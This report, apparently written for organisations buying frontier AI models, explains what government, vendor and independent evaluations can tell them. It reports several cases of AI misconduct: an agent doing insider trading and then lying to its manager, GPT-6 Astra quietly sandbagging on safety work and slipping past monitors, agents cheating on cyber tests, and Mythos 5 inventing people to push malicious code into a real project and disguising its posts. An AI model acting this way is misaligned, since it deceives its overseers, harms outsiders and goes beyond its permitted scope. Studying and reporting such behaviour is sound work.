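# What government, vendor and third-party evaluations tell buyers of frontier AI models

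## What a buyer needs to know and who tests frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop these models and sell access to them, directly or through products such as coding assistants and customer-service tools. Government scientists, the companies' own staff and outside research groups test the models, some before release and some after. Auditors examine the companies themselves. An organisation deciding whether to deploy a model can use all of this as evidence, although hardly any testers design their tests with that decision in mind.

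The organisation making the decision, public or private, is the buyer. The company that develops the model and sells access to it is the vendor. Before deploying, a buyer needs answers to five questions:

- Does the model do the job, with the buyer's own documents, languages and software?
- How often does it fail, and how visibly? A mistake that a clerk spots at once may cost less than a rarer one that looks right.
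- Can someone misuse or manipulate it? A stranger might, for instance, hide instructions in an email that the model will read.
- Are the data safe? The buyer needs to know where its prompts and files go, who can read them and how long the vendor keeps them.
- Will the model stay available, and will it stay the same?

Customers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 faced the last two questions within days of its launch on June 9, 2026. On June 10, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company was retreating from hidden limits on the model after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic wrote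 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors.

Access came back on July 1 with a new classifier (a filter that screens requests). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* quoted Anthropic's admission that this filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to a different model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. With Fable 5, Anthropic had also started to require 30-day retention of customer data to study attacks on the safeguards. So a firm that tried the model on June 10 and liked it lost access for nearly three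 weeks, then got back a somewhat different product under the same name.

### Who does the testing

The best-known government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a US centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was called CAISI until it became CAISSI in the second half of 2026. Both work for governments first. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written under its former name, the AI Safety Institute, gives the institute's mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of AI safety. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) includes industry among the intended readers of its published overview, but the detailed findings go to AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. Vendors give both bodies access voluntarily, sometimes before release and under written agreements.

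The vendor has by far the best access. Its staff can test unfinished versions, switch safeguards off, inspect the training data and see how people use the model. They test the model to decide whether and how to release it, and the vendor then reports some of the results in a system card, a document issued with the model. Because the vendor is selling the model and chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, a buyer should read a system card as it would any manufacturer's data sheet.

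Independent evaluators are organisations outside government and the vendor that test models or review the vendor's evidence. METR and Apollo Research, for example, have worked with UK AISI. Independent evaluators may write for the public, a funder or the vendor. UK AISI argues for outside testing on the grounds that a third party has no conflict of interest, including when choosing which risks to examine. That is a good argument, but it is somewhat weaker when the evaluator depends on the vendor for access. The vendor decides which evaluators get early versions and internal records and which see only what any customer can buy.

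Auditors check a company's practices or claims against stated criteria. They read policies, sample records and interview staff, but may not test the model itself. The company being audited usually hires them and can show customers the resulting certificate or report.

### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For example, a tester might give a model a set of accounts containing a planted error and check whether it finds the error. Government testers are more often interested in dangerous abilities, and they may reduce or remove a model's safeguards to measure what it can do without them. In an early example, the AI Safety Institute (2024) put 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023 and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. Such a figure doesn't show whether an ordinary customer would get the answers. Whether a high score is good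 also depends on the buyer, since a research laboratory might want a model with that ability and the operator of a homework app might not.

A safeguard evaluation tests how well refusals, filters and monitoring prevent misuse. For example, a tester might pose as a customer and try to get a shop's chatbot to reveal someone else's address. When UK AISI and the company Faculty AI tried similar attacks with more serious targets on 2023 models, basic prompting broke the safeguards immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. Safeguards have improved greatly since then. Anthropic reported that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic did not claim that the model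 could resist all narrower methods, and it expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving people or exceeding its instructions. Suppose an office assistant built on a model is asked to book a meeting room, finds every room taken and cancels a colleague's booking to make space. Nobody told it to do that, and no outsider manipulated it. Apollo Research tested a more serious case, which the UK institute described in 2024. A model acted as a trading agent for a fictional company in trouble. It had been told that insider trading is illegal, and then a simulated colleague passed it a tip about a coming merger. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time, and when its manager asked, it frequently and falsely denied having inside information. The institute warned against drawing any conclusion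 from this one invented scenario about how often models behave like this in real use.

Buyers also need to know whether the testers evaluated a model or a product. A product adds a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), tools, filters and often a search over the customer's files. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment, a propensity evaluation, on Mythos 5, found a low level of misaligned behaviour, and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar. That is a fair inference for a tendency that comes from training. It would be a bad one for safeguards, because the two products' safeguards differ, and a weaker one for another company's product that lets the model use new tools.

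A company audit can establish things that testing the model cannot, such as who at the vendor can read customers' prompts. A vendor could pass that audit with no faults and still sell a model that makes arithmetic errors.

### From a test result to the buyer's own use

A test result holds for one configuration, on one set of tasks, at one level of elicitation, on one date. A buyer can draw conclusions about its own use only if the result carries over on all four counts. Suppose an insurer wants a model to read claim letters and draft replies, and has found a published score of 80% on a set of customer-service tasks.

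The configuration is the exact model version, settings, system prompt, tools and safeguards in use. The testers may have tested the model directly, with a prompt they wrote. The insurer will probably buy the model inside a claims package, where a software supplier has added its own prompt, a document search and another filter. Any of these additions could raise or lower the score.

A buyer also needs to know which tasks a test used. A test made up of typed English questions about refunds gives little evidence of how a model will handle scanned letters about water damage. AI Safety Institute staff found that performance varied greatly even between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor result in one area did not show how a model would perform in the others. They also cautioned that automated tests do not mirror real-world use and that nobody should base strong claims on them alone.

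Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance. They may refine the prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks, allow many attempts, or build a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and work in steps. An evaluator looking for danger tries to find the most a model can do, so an insurer's staff, who will type a request once and accept the first answer, may get much worse results than the published score suggests. A determined attacker may get better results than the score suggests. The UK institute acknowledged that its own methods had "a long way to go" before they approached what a well-motivated actor could achieve. Scores can also come out too high when testers tune their prompts on the same tasks that they later use for the test, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

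The date matters partly because vendors change their products, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A result can also become outdated when the vendor changes nothing. The institute's reasons for retesting included outside developments, such as a new agent framework that gets more out of an existing model or a newly discovered way around its safeguards. A safeguard result from March may be of little use in June if somebody published a new attack in May.

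When a link is broken, the published score can still be accurate, but it measures something other than what the insurer is buying. In practice the links hold to varying degrees, and a buyer can often mend one cheaply, for example by running a few hundred of its own old letters through the product it intends to buy. Careful testing does not make up for an irrelevant set of tasks.

### Tested is not approved

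Neither CAISI nor UK AISI licenses models. By contrast, in the United States a drug company generally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it may sell a new medicine, and an airliner design needs a certificate from the aviation regulator. Those agencies can refuse, and their approval applies to a defined product. UK AISI said in 2024 that it was "not a regulator", did not aim to designate any system as "safe", and took no responsibility for vendors' release decisions. Its staff thought the science was too young for certification.

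The US has chosen not to require licences for frontier models. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had compared their plans for overseeing AI to an "FDA for AI". But Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. Under section 3(c), the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the framework could leave a gap if major developers decline to take part.

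The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, then forced the model off the market with an export-control directive three days after launch. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, had sent the letter. Anthropic understood the reason to be a newly reported jailbreak, which it considered minor, and complained that the letter gave no specifics. Whoever was right about the jailbreak, customers who had taken the earlier testing as clearance were mistaken. Anthropic later said that CAISI researchers had tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". That is encouraging, but the quote comes from the seller and covers only the safeguards.

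### The two bodies and their mandates

In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave it the job of making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security (especially cyber, biological and chemical), and comparing American systems with those of adversaries. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match the 2025 list almost word for word,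 with "SI" for "AI". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) noted that the order defines "Super Intelligence" using the existing legal definition of "Artificial Intelligence".

According to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's; in November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader, and its officials had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office.

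UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* directed it to focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

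That narrowing matters to some buyers. In its first months the institute had asked a model for career advice on behalf of invented teenagers. For one who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and usually suggested historian instead. A school or a recruitment firm would want that test repeated on the model it is about to buy, and will probably have to run it itself.

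## How governments test a model before release

A government test before release starts with an agreement, because neither CAISI nor UK AISI can compel a vendor to hand over an unreleased model. The vendor then gives the testers access, often to a version with fewer safeguards than customers will get. The testers choose which dangers to look for, run automated tasks, and bring in human experts where the results look worrying. Sometimes they also study whether people do better at a task with the model's help. They send their findings to the vendor, which decides what to fix and when to release.

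### The agreement and the access it brings

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The earlier partners, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed in 2024. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios that both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

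The agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. They also allow testing in classified settings. This matters because a realistic test of whether a model can help with a weapon, for example, may depend on secret knowledge of how an attacker would proceed, which testers can't put into a prompt on an ordinary commercial server. Specialists from other parts of the US government can take part in the tests, and they give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security.

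By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many took place before release, so the figure reflects the centre's experience, but buyers cannot tell from it whether CAISI tested a particular product.

UK AISI announced its own collaboration with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI. It covers high-risk capabilities, safeguards and research on how society can withstand AI's effects. UK AISI had also widened its work with Google DeepMind the previous December. The two governments sometimes test models together, as they did with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

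Vendors often give testers a model with reduced or removed safeguards, because an attacker may later find a way around them. UK AISI can switch off a vendor's cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests. For some work, it can also read a model's full chain of thought, the reasoning text the model produces before it acts.

### From quick tests to slow ones

Vendors will not delay a launch for months of testing. In October 2024 the AI Safety Institute described a pilot scheme with three tiers, in which a worrying result at one tier triggers the next. The light tier uses automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. The standard tier takes another week or two, during which staff tune prompts by hand, devise new attacks and read individual successes and failures. The elevated tier adds full expert red-teaming, sometimes with a study of human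 users, and can take several weeks.

The institute called this an ideal it was still working towards, and it admitted that if the quick tests miss an ability, nobody starts the slow ones. How often that happens was an open question in 2024.

Automated testing begins with question sets. UK AISI has private sets for chemistry and biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. A language model grades the answers against an expert-written marking scheme, and staff compare its grades with human ones. Other automated tests give the model tools and a task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for instance, an agent must find a piece of data hidden in a computer system. A cyber range is a larger test in which the agent must work through a simulated network over many steps.

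These tests are easy to score because the agent either finds the data or doesn't, but the scores can be misleading. An agent that finds the data through a shortcut the designers overlooked hasn't shown the skill they meant to measure. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This is one reason the institute has built software for reading agents' transcripts.

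In expert red-teaming, people with relevant experience try to get something harmful out of the model. They may work through the known steps of a particular crime, or start with a broad goal such as making a lot of money and see how far the model gets. Red-teamers notice things that a marking scheme would miss. But the work is slow, and in 2024 the institute usually tried each scenario only once. One success shows that a harmful result is possible but provides very little evidence of how often it would occur.

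### Uplift studies

A model that can answer questions about a dangerous subject may still not make anyone more dangerous, because a novice may not know what to ask or may misread the answer, and a search engine might be just as useful. An uplift study measures how much the model actually helps people. Researchers give participants a task, let some of them use the model and others only existing tools such as internet search, and compare the results. The uplift is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it.

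Suppose that 20 out of 50 people complete a laboratory task with search alone, and 30 out of another 50 complete it with a model. The uplift is 20 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 40 points. Halving that range would take about four times as many participants, all of whom have to be recruited, supervised and kept interested.

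Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so they choose a harmless task that needs similar skills, and the conclusion depends on how similar the task is. The results also depend on who takes part, because a model that adds little to a professor's work may add a lot to a student's. For these reasons the British institute uses uplift studies sparingly, partly to learn what scores on the cheaper automated tests should cause concern.

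The US is still working out its methods. NIST is taking public comments on a draft guide, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, until February 22, 2027. An earlier draft covered automated benchmarks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for making evaluations valid and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge".

A company could use the same design to find out whether a model helps its own staff. UK AISI ran a pilot study of this kind on common workplace tasks with the government's Future of Work Unit in early 2026, although AISI's programme is mostly about harm.

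### What UK AISI measures

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) is the fullest public account of the institute's results and draws on work with more than 30 models. It covers cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards and effects on people. The institute intended it to show trends rather than compare individual products. A year later, parts of it are badly out of date, especially on hacking.

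In the cyber tests, staff sort tasks by the experience a human would need. At the end of 2025, models could complete apprentice-level tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and one model had become the first to complete a task that normally requires ten years' experience. The length of the tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, the institute was reporting that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trend lines.

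Results on the ranges follow the same pattern. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then spent five months on a much harder range called Zero Energy, which the security firm SpecterOps helped build and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed at the design stage. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted weakness. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

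*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median computing cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The institute's chief executive had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

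Those numbers came from a range that was easier to attack than a well-run company's network would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The model's cyber safeguards were also off.

In chemistry and biology, the institute compares models with people who hold PhDs in the subject. These experts averaged 48% on the chemistry questions and 38% on the biology questions. By 2025 the best model beat the experts' biology score by 60% in relative terms, which implies a score of about 61%. Models were also up to 90% better than experts at helping someone work out why a laboratory experiment had failed. They could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but had trouble assembling them in the right order.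 Two posts from October 2026 cover specialised biological software instead of general models. One describes a test of whether coding agents can rebuild such tools from published papers. If they can, it would be harder to control who has the tools.

Autonomy tests measure skills that a model would need to escape human control. Success on simplified self-replication tasks, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Success on ordinary software tasks that would take a person more than an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%. The institute also checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. As of December 2025, it had seen models do this when prompted to, but had no evidence of any doing so spontaneously.

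That last finding now needs qualifying. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that the model had quietly underperformed on safety research work and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. This happened in OpenAI's own research, not in a government evaluation. But every capability test assumes that the model performs as well as it can, and testers can no longer take that for granted.

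To test safeguards, the institute's experts try to break them and record how much effort it takes. They have found weaknesses in every system they have tested, but the expert time needed for a jailbreak differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems of the time. A few months later, testers had found no universal jailbreak that worked on Fable 5. Some defences therefore withstand initial testing, but they may not still hold a year later.

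The work on human influence uses large experiments with members of the public. Researchers measure, for example, how far a conversation with a model shifts someone's opinion, or run randomised trials to see whether people become emotionally dependent on it. The 2025 report found that models were getting more persuasive and that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social contact. In 2026 the institute added a test of whether an AI system discloses that it is an AI when asked, covering five languages in both text and speech. It also found that the way users phrase a request affects how readily the model tells them what they want to hear, known as sycophancy. These two studies might be more useful to a firm buying a customer-service bot than anything in the cyber work.

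### Feedback and release

The testers give their findings to the vendor, which may use them to patch a weakness or strengthen a filter. This is probably the most direct way government testing helps customers, since they get the repaired product even if they never hear about the flaw. The benefit depends on the vendor having the time and the will to act. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026, and OpenAI launched the model roughly a week later. A vendor can adjust a filter in a week but could hardly retrain the model.

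An alarming result does not necessarily stop a launch either. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and UK AISI said its results supported that view. OpenAI still released the model, with safeguards in place that UK AISI had switched off for its test.

### The incident of July 2026

Testing without safeguards has risks. In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an old one in 122 runs across seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5, released about seven weeks earlier, accounted for 43 of the runs. The vendors' cyber classifiers were off, and the agents had open internet access so they could download tools, as was normal in the institute's cyber tests. On July 28, security staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network and stopped every run within about an hour.

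UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on human vigilance.

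The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs, nine runs of Mythos 5 and one of GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't independent, so these counts don't show that Mythos 5 misbehaves 21% of the time on such tasks. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The testers bore some of the responsibility. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted area. The testers also had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone, because they did not think a model trained to behave well needed that instruction. However, the institute noted that agents also went outside the permitted area in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

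Afterwards, the institute began requiring staff to justify internet access, which had been the default in cyber work. It also began building tighter network controls, live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard. The institute also began searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour that had gone unnoticed. In the United States, CAISI has since announced its own key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

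### What the replays showed

Mythos 5 had described the people it was deceiving as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it had mistaken them for part of the test, confusing instructions would mostly explain the incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the episode in a simulation with no internet connection.

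On long tasks a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack, added facts to it, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let Mythos 5 carry on. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. After about four additions it answered correctly more often than not, but even with 16 it went ahead with the attack in every sample. When the investigators also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still went ahead in 3 out of 25 samples.

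The model often had bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In one case it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. All of the clearly invalid arguments the investigators found, across all the models, supported the conclusion that would let the model finish its task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They are less sure about its cause, since they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

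*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Anthropic investigated the behaviour itself and judged it severe. Before the June launch, the company's automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in the same underlying model. The two findings are compatible, because a model can behave well on most tasks and badly on a long, frustrating one. But a buyer who had read only the earlier assessment would not have expected the model's behaviour in July.

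### GPT-6 Astra and the problem of simulated tests

The institute next tested this behaviour entirely in simulation, with one language model inventing the websites, files and people that another encountered. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI gave it simulated hacking challenges, again with the cyber classifiers off, to see whether it would attack outsiders. It did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models, the institute reported in September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) gives a figure close to the 32% in Järviniemi and colleagues' later comparison of eight models over 100 scenarios.

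| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Runs in which it stated that its tool results were fake |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

The right-hand column shows why the left should be read with caution. GPT-6 Astra nearly always recognised that its surroundings were invented, so it may have done things there that it would not do to real people, though its attacks still broke the rules of its task. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, which may have made them behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The improvement from 60% to almost nothing could therefore come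 from better training, better detection of tests, or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says the institute and Anthropic disagree on this point, but the institute's published position is that it cannot tell which explanation is right.

A score of zero doesn't show why a model held back. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both score zero in the table for trying to deliver malicious code. GPT-5.5's main stated reason for holding back was a practical obstacle, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Opus 5.5 therefore looks like the safer choice for an agent with wide permissions.

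It is hard to see how a test could be both safe and realistic. The test with real internet access produced convincing evidence but put strangers at risk. The simulated tests avoided that risk, but some of the models detected the simulation.

### What a buyer can take from such a test

Government testing gives buyers the best public evidence on severe misuse. A company should take the Zero Energy result seriously even if it does not plan to buy GPT-6.2 Astra, because it might one day be the target of a similar attack. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

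The same result is much less useful as a description of the product on sale, because the institute tested a pre-release version with its cyber safeguards disabled. Buyers will get the commercial version with safeguards on. A security firm that wants a model to probe its clients' networks, with their permission, may find that the commercial version refuses much of the work, and only a test of that version would show this.

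The findings on dangerous tendencies carry over somewhat better, since a tendency that comes from training doesn't vanish when the vendor adds a filter. But Järviniemi and colleagues tested only hacking challenges, so their findings give an accounts department no reason to expect its assistant to invent fake colleagues. Anyone who plans to leave an agent alone for hours with a difficult task, internet access and a set of passwords does have good reason to restrict what it can reach, as well as telling it how to behave. Monitoring the agent's reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour in a similar incident with Mythos 5, because the model's bad arguments made its actions look acceptable.

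These tests don't cover most of a buyer's other questions. A cyber range won't show a hospital how often a model leaves out an allergy when it summarises discharge letters. The testers don't measure accuracy on a particular customer's work, and UK AISI no longer focuses on bias. Privacy, uptime and contract terms depend on how the vendor runs its service, which a test of the model doesn't examine.

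## Which government findings reach the public

The vendor usually learns more from a government test than anyone else outside government, because it supplied the model and needs to know which requests got through a filter to repair it. Other government agencies also learn a good deal. In the United States they take part in the tests, and in Britain they receive UK AISI's detailed findings.

A few outside organisations, which the US government calls trusted partners, may also get a powerful model before its general release so that they can look for weaknesses in their own systems. Early access doesn't mean they see the test results. In late June 2026, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small number of trusted partners at the government's request, and officials had to approve each one, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

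Everyone else, including nearly every buyer, sees only what a government or a vendor chooses to publish. That is still a fair amount in Britain, but it has shrunk sharply in the United States since June 2026.

### Reports on named models

In November 2024 the US and UK institutes published a joint report on their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed in December by one on OpenAI's o1. Both reports named the model, compared its results in biology, hacking and software development with those of other models, and explained the methods. These models are long out of date, but the same kind of report on a current model would be useful to buyers.

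The institutes had no obligation to publish their findings. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models but did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

UK AISI still publishes posts about named models. Some are unflattering, such as its September 2026 post on GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outsiders in simulations. The posts also describe the test conditions, including, for example, that the vendor's cyber safeguards were off. The institute's trends report pools results from many models, so it is less useful to a company choosing between two products.

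Vendors publish other findings, sometimes by describing the institute's tests in a system card. These descriptions often appear on the day of release, when buyers most want them, but the vendor normally decides how much space the government's findings get. The same caution applies to vendor announcements, such as the one in which Anthropic quoted CAISI's praise for Fable 5's new safeguards.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

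The White House issued Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gives three departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable ones. The departments are the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Department of War (the Department of Defense), which acts through the National Security Agency (NSA).

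A model that passes a threshold in the classified process becomes a "covered frontier model", but the order doesn't specify the threshold. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War. When the three departments design the system, the officials they must consult include the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

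Under the framework, a vendor can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although press reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a vendor plans to give its partners a model on September 1, the government could start testing it on August 2, and the public might not get it until October. Thirty days is a maximum, so a vendor that offered the government two days would still be within the wording of the order. An earlier draft reportedly allowed for 90 days.

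The order directs officials to share the cyber assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It does not mention customers or require a public summary. A buyer could not use the order to demand a result, because Section 5 includes the usual statement that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government.

Section 3(c) rules out compulsory licensing or clearance, so the government cannot use the order to make a vendor submit a model or wait for an answer. The order also does not treat the end of the 30 days as approval.

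Two limits would remain even if the government published everything. The tests concern hacking, as Stanciuc (2026) stressed in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, so a model could fall well below the threshold and still be good at helping someone make a poison. The framework also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Two people at a White House meeting in August said officials had told companies they would not put such models through the voluntary tests for now, 高 reported. A buyer planning to run an open model on its own servers can therefore expect no findings from this process.

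### The halt on CAISI's reports

A week after the order, CAISI stopped reporting publicly on the models it reviewed. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on June 9, citing unnamed sources. According to the Journal's account, as relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

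The centre was to keep testing models and working with other agencies, so the instruction affected readers more than testing. Some officials thought the order assigned work CAISI was already doing to a new group.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within weeks. In a letter dated June 26, he asked Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the two bodies to work together, but he argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's public work on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Budd did not say so, but the second argument applies equally to American products.

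The pause has continued, and on November 8 ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun in August to ask why. That description is slightly too broad, since the centre kept publishing reports on Chinese models and still works on methods in public. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November, the centre asked for comments on its draft guide to uplift studies, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

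This kind of guidance may help a laboratory or a large company run better tests of its own, but a hospital can't use it to find out how the model it is considering performed.

### The unreleased framework

The White House announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials reviewed the document with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called it a "current draft", so the framework may not have been final when the White House announced it.

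The White House had no plans to publish its AI framework. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only companies taking part in the process would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner.

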